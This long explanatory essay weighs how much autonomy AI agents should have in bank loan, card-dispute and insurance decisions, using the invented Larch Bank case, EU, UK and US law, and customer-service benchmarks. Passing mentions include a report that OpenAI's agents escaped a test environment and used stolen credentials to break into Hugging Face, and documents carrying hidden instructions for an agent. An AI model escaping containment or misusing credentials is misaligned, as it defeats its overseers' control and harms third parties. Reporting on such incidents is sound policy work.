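| Post a temporary $240 credit | Larch may lose $240 | Usually | Agent acts alone up to a cap |
| Reject the $240 claim | He loses $240 | Yes, if someone spots the error | A person approves at first; sampled review after a good trial |
| Block his card | He may be stranded abroad | The block, but not the missed flight | Agent acts at once; a person checks within the hour |
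| Approve the $12,000 loan | The nurse may take on debt she cannot repay | Hardly, once the money is spent | Agent acts within policy limits after a long trial |
| Refuse the loan | She keeps paying credit card interest | Only if someone notices | A person approves each refusal |

Prior approval is not always the safer choice. In the blocked card example, if a thief has the card, he can keep spending while the case waits for a reviewer.

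The two loan rows differ because missed payments reveal a bad approval, but nothing similar reveals a wrongful refusal. So Larch could let the agent approve straightforward applications and send all proposed refusals to a loan officer. Larch would also need to catch applications that lapse without a formal refusal, perhaps by treating a third request for the same document as a refusal.

Similarly, an insurer could let an agent pay small roof claims but not reject them, and a retailer could let one refund a customer for an empty parcel but not ban that customer for claiming too often.

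### When a review is worth its cost

Estimating the expected gain from human review helps to decide which cases people should check. The gain per case is the agent's error rate, times the harm from an error, times the share of errors that reviewers catch. A review is worthwhile if this gain exceeds its cost.

If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, reviewing a $40 refund saves an average of 0.02 × $40 × 0.5 = $0.40. (The share of errors reviewers actually catch is a factual question with its own evidence.) If a review costs $4, the company spends ten times what it saves. Reviewing the $240 chair dispute saves an average of $2.40, which is still less than the cost of the review.

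Suppose a mistaken loan refusal costs the applicant $3,000. The nurse would lose about that much if she carried the $12,000 on her cards for two and a half years at a rate ten percentage points above the loan's. The gain from a review is then 0.02 × $3,000 × 0.5 = $30, slightly more than its $25 cost. If reviewers caught fewer than about 42% of the errors, the review would cost more than it gained.

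The calculation is more useful when error rates differ between groups of cases. Suppose Larch refuses 800 of its 2,000 monthly applicants, 16 of them wrongly. If loan officers review all 800, they spend $20,000 and prevent eight mistakes worth $24,000. Suppose also that 100 of the refused applicants, including ten of the 16 refused wrongly, have two employers. If the officers review only those 100 files, they spend $2,500 and prevent five mistakes worth $15,000. The net gain rises from $4,000 to $12,500. This is a good argument for directing review to the riskiest cases, but it leaves eleven people a month wrongly refused, compared with eight when officers review every refusal.

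Much also depends on whose harm the company counts. The nurse bears the $3,000 harm, not Larch. If Larch counted only its own lost profit of, say, $600, the gain from a review would be $6, and it would conclude that it should review no refusals.

### Moving up and down in stages

Larch does not know the dispute agent's error rate in advance, so supporters would have Larch give the agent little autonomy at first and measure the rate. The rollout could have four stages.

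In shadow running, employees decide the disputes as before while the agent separately decides the same ones, and the agent's decisions have no effect on customers. Where the two disagree, another person works out which decision was right. This review matters because employees make mistakes too, and an agent that merely matched them would repeat those mistakes.

The agent then proposes a decision in each case, and an employee must approve it before it takes effect. Larch records how often employees change the proposal and why. If employees make fewer changes over time, the agent may have improved, or the employees may have stopped reading the proposals.

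With sampled review, most of the agent's decisions take effect directly, and employees review a share of them afterward. A 5% sample would mean 500 disputes a month. The sample has to be random, because employees who review only complaints will miss the customers who gave up without complaining.

In the final step, the agent acts within caps. It might settle claims of up to $100 without routine review, subject to a limit on total daily payouts. Larger claims would go to a person. These caps may not hold if the agent misbehaves.

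Larch should fix the conditions for each move before the trial begins, because nobody has a result to defend yet. Before moving an agent up a stage, it might require a minimum number of cases, an error rate below a stated limit both overall and for particular groups of customers, and the agreement of someone who does not gain from the launch. It also needs conditions for moving an agent down, and these should take effect faster. A serious error, a new model version, a new tool or a sudden rise in claims could each send the agent back a stage until employees have checked it.

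### What 300 clean cases prove

If the loan agent completes 300 cases in shadow running without a serious error, a manager might find this reassuring and want to give it more autonomy.

If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of getting through 300 cases without one would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, a clean run of 300 therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. At Larch's volume, a 1% rate would mean serious errors in 20 loan cases a month. The upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean cases, so Larch would need about 3,000 clean cases to lower it to 0.1%, or two loans a month. Larch receives that many applications in six weeks, so delay is a weak reason to refuse the longer trial.

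The bound also assumes that the people checking the trial would notice every serious error. If they would spot only half, a clean run of 300 is compatible with a true error rate of 2%, or 40 loans a month.

The trial's evidence is much weaker for small groups. If 5% of applicants have two employers, the trial included about 15 of them. Fifteen cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 18% for people like the nurse. Larch can fix this by adding a few hundred such files from its archives, but it has no files to add for situations it has never met, such as a new type of payslip or an uploaded document with hidden instructions for the agent.

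### Objections and replies

The calculations above mostly treat errors as independent, but a single flaw in an agent can hurt every applicant with a second job. An agent with an average error rate of 2% may be wrong about a few people at random or nearly always wrong about a small group. The second is worse for that group and harder for Larch to defend. Supporters reply that tiers can account for this if Larch measures errors by group and considers the worst plausible week as well as the average one. The OCC's framework similarly suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This reply is sound but limited, because Larch can only measure errors for the groups it thinks to check.

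A more serious difficulty is that the company classifies its own agent and saves money if the tier is low. It chooses the harm figure, the sample and the definition of a serious error, and any of these choices can let a failing agent pass without the company saying anything false.

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the third party would run private tests. One test starts with the agent working alone and adds human help round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. If Larch's agent classified incomes well enough only when a loan officer answered its questions, it would belong at the consultant level. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new setting, the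 certificate would lapse and need renewal.

Certification would stop a company from describing an agent as closely supervised when it is not. It would do less to improve the agent's decisions, because the certificate covers how much the agent involves people, and an agent can consult a loan officer constantly and still treat part-time workers unfairly. The proposal would also allow for-profit companies to issue certificates, and a certifier that depends on developers for its income has some reason to be lenient.

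Bank examiners are probably the better check for now. They can compare a bank's tiers with those of similar banks and ask why one lender classifies loan refusals as low risk. Retailers' refund agents have no such examiner, so the objection still has almost no answer in retail.

Small steps can also add up to a large one that nobody would have approved. Suppose Larch raises the dispute agent's cap five times, each time checking only that the change adds no more than 20 wrong rejections a month. Every step could pass and still leave 100 more wrong rejections a month than at the start. The remedy is to compare each stage with the original arrangement and set a limit on the total increase. This takes little work, so there is little reason to leave it out.

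The loss of staff is harder to remedy. Once the agent handles most disputes, Larch has a strong financial reason to let go of the sixteen or so people who used to handle them. If the agent then fails and the rules require a person to approve each case again, nobody is left to do it. Supporters can answer that Larch should keep enough trained people to run the earlier stage, and the OCC's framework mentions fallback processes. But those people cost money every month and may be idle for years, so they are an obvious target for the next round of cuts.

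The deepest disagreement is about whether harm is the right thing to measure. In the example with 800 refusals, the cheaper arrangement leaves three more people wrongly refused each month and saves $8,500 on balance. An opponent would say that each of those three was entitled to a fair hearing, and that savings elsewhere do not compensate them. Most supporters accept part of this and would treat legal rights as fixed, applying the arithmetic only to what remains. Larch could then never weigh the harm of refusing people for being married against the cost of a review. Supporters add that loan officers make mistakes too, and that no arrangement gives everyone a correct decision.

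They can also offer a review on request after a refusal. Each review costs $25 only when somebody uses it, and people who know the bank has made a mistake are more likely to ask. This would help the nurse, who knows what she earns and can see the figure is wrong. It would help less if the agent had read her payslips correctly but decided that two part-time jobs were not "stable employment", since she would have no figure to check.

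## The view that the law must guarantee human decisions and set limits

Under the graduated approach, Larch Bank decides whether to review the nurse's case again, because it sorts its own agents into tiers and weighs the costs. Supporters of new law would take that choice away from the bank. They would give anyone facing a serious decision a legal right to have a human make it, and they would ban some uses of agents.

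### Why a customer might need a guarantee

The nurse can compare interest rates before she applies, but she cannot compare how lenders read payslips, and no lender would negotiate that with her. She can only apply elsewhere. This helps if lenders make different mistakes, but if they use the same model, the next bank may refuse her for the same reason. In *The Mills Review*, his inquiry for the FCA, Sheldon Mills (2026) warns that lenders with similar underwriting models could withdraw together from the same groups of customers.

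Companies can also profit when refusing customers takes little work. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly rejects 100 roof claims worth $8,000 each. If ten of the homeowners complain and win, the insurer pays them $80,000 and keeps $720,000. When an adjuster had to spend two hours on each rejection and sign it, the work discouraged careless refusals, and the adjuster might have refused to sign the fiftieth. An agent can issue another rejection with almost no work. This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it. Mistaken rejections mostly don't show up in the accounts, as mistaken payments do, so managers who keep adjusting the agent to reduce visible errors will make it stricter. Lenders have less to gain, since they earn nothing from people they refuse. Even so, Larch would lose only $600 in profit from a mistake that costs the nurse $3,000.

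The third argument is that some decisions should be made by a person the customer can persuade. The nurse might explain that she has worked at both hospitals for six years and that the second has just offered her more shifts. A loan officer can accept a reason that nobody foresaw when the bank wrote its policy, and a manager can later ask the officer to defend the decision. Neither is possible with a scorecard. Agents complicate this argument because a language model can also take in the nurse's explanation, perhaps more patiently than a tired loan officer. If a human decision matters only because somebody listens, a good enough agent might be an adequate substitute.

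Many supporters also want human decisions because they consider it disrespectful to settle something serious in a person's life when no human being has considered her case or taken responsibility for the result. Error rates can neither prove nor refute this belief. But few people would feel insulted if software refunded a $5 fee, or even approved their loan, so the belief supports a guarantee of a human decision for serious refusals much better than a guarantee for every decision now automated.

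The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1978 France prohibited companies and public bodies from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and kept it in its current data protection law.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the customer never objects.

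There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the customer's interests.
- The customer has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

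If Larch had a branch in Frankfurt, it would probably rely on the contract exception, and the argument would be about whether automated decisions are "necessary". A bank with 2,000 applications a month could hire loan officers to decide them, so automation may be cheaper without being necessary. A bank with two million applications a month has a stronger case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the point in companies' favour by stating that the exception applies even if a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act described below.

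If the exception applies, a person reviews the nurse's case only after the refusal, and only if she asks. For many borrowers, Article 22 therefore amounts to a right of appeal, although it is known as a right to a human decision.

The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies can also try to avoid it by having an employee click "refuse". The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A customer will struggle to show that the employee who refused her lacked that authority and competence, or never opened her file.

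### When a score is the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked for the data behind the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight it gave each factor, calling this a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

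The court disagreed. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and the lender "draws strongly" on that score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried that customers would otherwise have no protection. The bureau would escape Article 22 because it decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

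The same reasoning could apply to an agent that prepares decisions, which is how large banks mostly use agents today. Suppose Larch's agent proposes 800 refusals a month and loan officers approve 790 of them. Larch would say that its officers decide. A court could ask how strongly they relied on the agent. The approval rate of nearly 99% would not be enough to show strong reliance, since the agent's proposals may simply be good. It would be stronger evidence if the officers had opened the payslips in only a few cases. Larch could also point out that SCHUFA involved two companies, whereas Larch holds both the agent's records and the officers', with no gap between them. The reasoning would be more likely to apply to a supplier that sells income figures to many lenders.

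EU lawmakers had already dealt with the word "solely" differently for borrowers. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives a consumer the right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee clicked to approve the result. She can give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess her. It generally covers loans of up to €100,000, so it would apply to a loan like the nurse's but not to a card dispute or a roof claim.

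### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the new rules took effect in February 2026, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate serious decisions. It may rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data.

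The company must still tell the customer about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. These rules do not apply if the decision had "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

A London lender could therefore let an agent refuse the nurse without showing that automation was necessary, and she could then ask for a person. She would have much the same right against a Frankfurt lender that relied on the contract exception. The British change matters more when a lender is designing its process, because the lender no longer has to justify automating the decision. Supporters of a guarantee dislike this because the customer has to notice the mistake and object. Supporters of existing duties would answer that the Consumer Duty protects her whether or not she objects.

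### What the EU AI Act asks of lenders

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems somewhat as product safety law regulates machinery. It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, which means rating people on their social behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The ban would probably apply if Larch's agent refused applicants because of rude posts it had found online, even if the posts predicted missed payments.

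The Act also lists high-risk uses, a tier below the banned ones, including assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. According to the Act's preamble, credit scores determine whether people can get money and essentials such as housing, electricity and telephone service, and scoring systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination. The list excludes fraud detection and does not mention card disputes, roof claims or shop refunds.

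The Act, like supporters of graduated autonomy, places a loan agent in a higher tier than a dispute agent. But legislators chose the tier, which partly answers the objection that companies classify their own agents. A supplier can still argue that a listed system belongs in a lower tier because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as an agent that assesses their finances does.

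The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer:

| | Provider | Deployer, such as a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the data for bias, documents the system and assesses whether it complies | Assesses the effect on customers' fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people who have the authority to do so |
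| During use | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, checks the data it enters and keeps logs for at least six months |
| Information | Tells the deployer about accuracy and known limits | Tells applicants that it uses a high-risk system |

A bank that builds its own agent has both sets of duties. Fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

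The AI Act does not require a person to approve each loan refusal. It requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. A bank could satisfy this with a human on the loop who watches hundreds of decisions go out. The nurse would get more help from the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, which let her bring her case to a person. The AI Act might still help people who never complain, because it requires checks on data and accuracy before the agent refuses anyone.

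These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments postponed them on 27 July that year, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections contain both deployers' and providers' duties, so lenders get as much extra time as their suppliers.

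AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the rule requiring people to know when they are dealing with an AI system kept its original date. For the next year, European applicants therefore have a right to know when they are chatting with an agent, but the Act's accuracy requirements for credit agents do not yet apply. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin, until their design changes significantly. That gives lenders a reason to launch early, though companies update agents so often that few could keep this exemption for long.

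### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed the first broad AI statute in the US in 2024. It would have required deployers to run risk management programmes, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). After xAI sued, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer while a replacement was on the way (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called the first law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

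The new law drops the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, and instead gives customers rights to notice, correction and review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators also widened the law's reach by removing the old exemptions for banks and credit unions and lowering the degree of influence a system must have over a decision to be covered.

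The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* largely avoids having to define an agent by covering any technology, including a scorecard, that processes personal data and produces output to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law applies only if the output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or recommending.

The law's scope still leaves some difficult cases. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. If Larch's agent only reported the nurse's income and a loan officer refused her, Larch might claim this exclusion, even though the agent's figure determined the result. The law also excludes fraud prevention, so it does not protect a traveller whose bank has blocked his only card. It covers insurance claims but not a shop's decision about refunding an empty parcel.

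After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The customer may correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. In the nurse's case, the primary evidence is her payslips. A reviewer would have to open them, not just read the agent's summary, to find the missing $400 a month.

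However, the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and much of the law's value depends on this phrase, which the law's definitions do not explain. If it means that a review must pay for itself, Larch could say that spending $25 to recover an average of $6 in profit is unreasonable, and decline to review any refusals. If the customer's loss also counts, the average gain is $30 and the nurse gets her review.

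The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to issue rules that clarify these rights. He published a draft on 6 October, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked him to reconsider it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules are issued. The attorney general has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind him. The complaint about timing is fair, since companies cannot build a review process around rules that appear weeks before the deadline. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, pressed for stronger rules at a hearing on the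 draft.

A customer cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### California's lending gap and its rule for doctors

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that they apply only to businesses that the state's consumer privacy law covers, which are mainly large companies and those that trade in personal data. The two states differ in several other ways:

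| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | It materially influences the decision | It replaces human decision-making, entirely or substantially |
| When the customer can reach a person | After an adverse outcome, on request | By opting out of automation, or in many cases by appealing to a person instead |
| Loans | Covered, including those from banks | On the list of serious decisions, but most of the data is exempt |
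| Insurance claims | Covered | Not on the list |

A lender in California can avoid the rules by having a qualified employee analyse the agent's output along with other relevant information and decide the case. The same lender would still be covered in Colorado.

The exemption for loan data matters more to the nurse. California's privacy law does not apply to personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already governs, which includes most of what a person tells a bank when applying for a loan. Larch itself is not exempt, so the rules could apply if its agent rejected her for a job as a teller, but they mostly do not apply when it rejects her for a loan.

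Colorado treats lenders less generously, though its law includes special provisions for creditors and insurers (Holland & Knight, 2026). For example, a lender does not have to send a second notice if its federal adverse action notice also meets the state's requirements. A national bank might still argue that federal banking law displaces Colorado's. That argument works if a state consumer law prevents or significantly interferes with the bank's exercise of its powers, but having to reread a few payslips may not be a significant interference.

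California has a much stricter rule for health insurance. A law that took effect in January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. An insurer's AI agent can still collect records and speed up approvals.

This is the clearest American example of a guaranteed human decision. A human must decide before the refusal takes effect, whether or not the patient asks and whether or not it is commercially reasonable. The rule is narrow, however. It does not cover a family's claim for a damaged roof, and state insurance law does not reach most employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly. Legislators who wanted to extend the rule to loans would have to decide who would fill the physician's role, because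 a loan officer has no licence to lose and no professional duty to the applicant.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state's law in court, but it cannot repeal that law.

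In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It targets laws on "the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Colorado's review right might well survive such a law because it concerns how companies use a system on customers, but Colorado's demands on developers would be at greater risk. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

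Consumer advocates see these proposals as a threat to ordinary customers. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins 130+ Groups Opposing Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2026) warns that one bill would stop states from protecting people against discrimination and other consumer harms. Companies can reasonably reply that fifty different review procedures would be expensive. A single federal right to review would meet that concern while still protecting customers, but the House and Senate drafts focus on the developers of powerful models.

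Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might also delay Colorado's law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on 1 January.

### Who is asking for more law

Several prominent calls for AI legislation in 2026 have little to do with loan refusals. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) includes the financial system among the things the attorneys general consider at risk. Their main evidence, however, was incidents in which AI companies lost control of their agents. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a library of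 AI software.

In their letter, the attorneys general ask Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, public investigations of incidents, safety leaders who are free from profit motives, and international cooperation (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). They also ask Congress to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce federal ones. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The attorneys general support binding rules on AI, but they do not ask for a customer's right to a person. Their request to leave state laws in place is the most useful one for the nurse because it protects laws like Colorado's.

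The British evidence is also mixed. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) presents the Mills Review as a call for tougher rules, and Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA needs greater authority. His review asks the FCA to examine, within three to six months, whether its rules should cover general-purpose chatbots that influence people's finances. It also recommends that the FCA consider seeking stronger powers over companies outside its current reach. Both proposals mostly concern technology companies rather than a bank's own lending agent.

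Mills finds the existing framework sound for agents inside banks but adds that full autonomy seems "unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". He warns that, at higher levels of autonomy, customers may be harmed before they are aware of it. He wants the FCA to watch how far firms go and judge when its rules need more than clarification. The FCA was more cautious, and its chair, Ashley Alder, replied by defending the principles-based approach. The call for more power therefore came from Mills, as the review's author, and did not commit the regulator.

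The House of Commons Treasury Committee was blunter in January 2026, concluding that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. Among other things, it asked the regulators to run stress tests for AI-related shocks. The FCA has since published its examples of good and poor practice and its statement on agents, which answer part of the criticism. The committee also did not propose requiring a person to decide each case.

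### Slower service, human bias and token review

How much a guarantee slows service and raises costs, the usual complaints about it, depends heavily on which decisions it covers. If a person had to make all 2,000 of Larch's monthly loan decisions, the 1,200 successful applicants would wait without benefit. If a person had to approve only the 800 refusals, the monthly cost of $20,000 would come to about $17 for each loan Larch makes. Only the applicants who could gain from a second look would wait, and federal law already gives Larch 30 days to answer them.

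The complaint is stronger for small disputes. If Larch rejects 3,000 of its 10,000 monthly disputes and each review takes fifteen minutes, it needs 750 hours of work a month, or nearly five full-time employees. A guarantee could then leave honest cardholders waiting longer for their money. Supporters can limit the guarantee to larger sums, or let people with small claims ask for a review, but they then have to choose a threshold. That involves trade-offs, much like those the supporters of graduated autonomy make, but legislators would make them in public and count the customer's loss.

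A second objection is that a right to a human decision exposes people to human prejudice. Loan officers discriminated long before anyone automated lending, and an agent might treat people more evenly. Supporters often reply that reviewers should be able to overturn only refusals, so that they can only help applicants. This reduces wrongful refusals but can still introduce bias. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses eight men and eight women a month, and reviewers overturn the refusals of six men but only two women. Wrongful refusals fall from sixteen to eight, but women now receive six of the eight. Larch would have to track who benefits from the reviews as closely as it tracks the agent. The prejudice of some reviewers justifies this tracking, but it is a weak reason to deny all sixteen applicants a human review.

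A more damaging objection is that human review may be token, which could make the guarantee worse than useless. An employee who must clear a hundred refusals before lunch will approve what the agent proposes. The company then tells the customer that a person considered her case, and it may argue under Article 22 or the British rules that the decision was not automated. How often reviewers catch an agent's errors under realistic conditions is an empirical question, but legislators can influence the rate. Colorado's definition helps because it describes what a reviewer must do. It would help more if it also limited caseloads and required a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

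If careful reviewers still miss most mistakes, opponents would say that the case for a guarantee fails and that companies should spend the money on better agents. Some supporters conclude instead that the agent should then not even prepare the decision, and that a person should read the file before seeing any recommendation. This would be slow and expensive, and at Larch it would remove most of the reason for having a loan agent. Supporters could justify it for a mortgage or a course of medical treatment, but would struggle to justify it for a $240 chair.

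## Whether agents apply policy consistently and fairly

The three views weigh human decisions differently, but all depend on how often agents decide wrongly and which customers those mistakes hurt. If Larch Bank's agent follows the loan policy more reliably than its loan officers do, a human decision protects the nurse less than supporters of a guarantee hope.

### How researchers test a customer-service agent

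Companies seldom publish their agents' error rates, so most public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers run on many models. The usual design for customer service comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of agents for airlines and online shops. Applied to the missing chair, it would work like this:

1. A second language model plays the cardholder. Its script might tell it that a $240 chair never came, and that it should mention the shop's tracking number only if the agent asks.
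2. The agent gets the bank's written policy and a set of tools that can read and change a copy of the bank's database.
3. The two exchange messages until the model playing the cardholder ends the conversation, which it does once the goal in its script is met.
4. Ordinary software compares the database with the correct final state, such as one open dispute, one temporary credit of $240 and no block on the card.

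The agent's messages must also contain any information that the task requires, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains. There is no partial credit. An agent that posts the $240 twice fails, even if it says it has resolved the dispute.

An agent can follow a bad process and still leave the database correct. If the man's claim deserved rejection, an agent that rejected it without looking at any evidence would pass, although Regulation Z requires a reasonable investigation. Newer tests try to detect such failures. *CXBench* (2026), which covers regulated customer service, checks separately whether the agent made the required disclosures and kept within limits on what it may promise. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers work in customer-record systems, can fail an agent for taking steps in the wrong order or for a forbidden action, even if the records end up correct.

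The simulated customer is probably the weakest part of the design. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for real users. A real traveller who is frightened because their card is blocked may leave out an essential fact, or give up after the second question. Test answers can also leak. According to Princeton's leaderboard page for *TAU-bench Airline*, the maintainers withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

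### What the scores have been

In 2024 the best models, such as GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks. In CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 test of sales and service work by Salesforce researchers, leading agents completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35% of those that took a conversation. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in *τ-knowledge* that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on its older airline, retail and telecom tasks.

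Researchers have responded with harder tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces the most relevant one here, τ-Banking, in which the agent works for an invented bank with 698 internal documents on its products and procedures. Each of the 97 tasks requires, on average, information from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the right procedure cannot carry it out.

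Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives newer scores for the same kind of task, and *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that change records in software products. The table shows the best result in each case.

| Test | Tasks completed on one attempt | Tasks completed on every repeated attempt |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | Under 50% | Under 25% over eight attempts, in retail |
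| τ-Banking, March 2026 (Shi and colleagues) | 25.5% | 13.4% over four attempts, with a different search tool |
| τ-Banking, March 2026, with the necessary documents supplied (Shi and colleagues) | 39.7% | 26.8% over four attempts |
| τ-Banking, later in 2026 (Sierra) | 37.4% | 20.6% over four attempts |
| τ³-Banking, newest scores (Artificial Analysis) | 51.3% | – |
| *E-Bench*, July 2026 | 73.8% | 58.8% over three attempts |

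The best banking score for agents that have to find the documents themselves has doubled since March 2026, though the testers did not all give the agents the same way to search. The top three models on the newest list, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, score within a point of one another.

A score of 51% does not mean that Larch's agent would get half its disputes wrong, because the designers steered many conversations toward difficult situations and one wrong entry fails the whole task. Larch's dispute agent would also need far fewer documents than an agent that handles everything from savings accounts to referral bonuses. But having fewer documents would not solve the whole problem, because even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best one completed only 40% of the tasks.

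Some of the failures would matter a great deal at Larch. In one task, the bank's system tells the agent that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credited the money without checking. In another, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise his credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that takes his requests in order will have the increase rejected. The largest group of failures the researchers describe, about 23%, came from searching inefficiently and guessing what a customer meant instead of asking.

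### Right on average and right every time

The last column of the table matters more for consequential decisions than the one before it. Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of dispute correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. It would have a 43% chance (0.9 to the eighth power) of getting eight such disputes right in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be right 98.7% of the time. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which requires twenty successes in a row. An agent that is right 90% of the time would achieve that only 12% of the time.

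Runs of eight matter even though each cardholder has only one dispute, because they help distinguish agents that have the same average accuracy but fail in different ways. Suppose Larch's disputes fall into ten equally common types. One agent always fails on missing deliveries and never on anything else, while another fails one time in ten on every type. Both are right 90% of the time. Larch can make the first agent safe by sending missing deliveries to its staff, but it can't trust the second with any type of dispute. The second would also give two cardholders with the same facts and evidence different answers, which is hard to defend to the one who lost.

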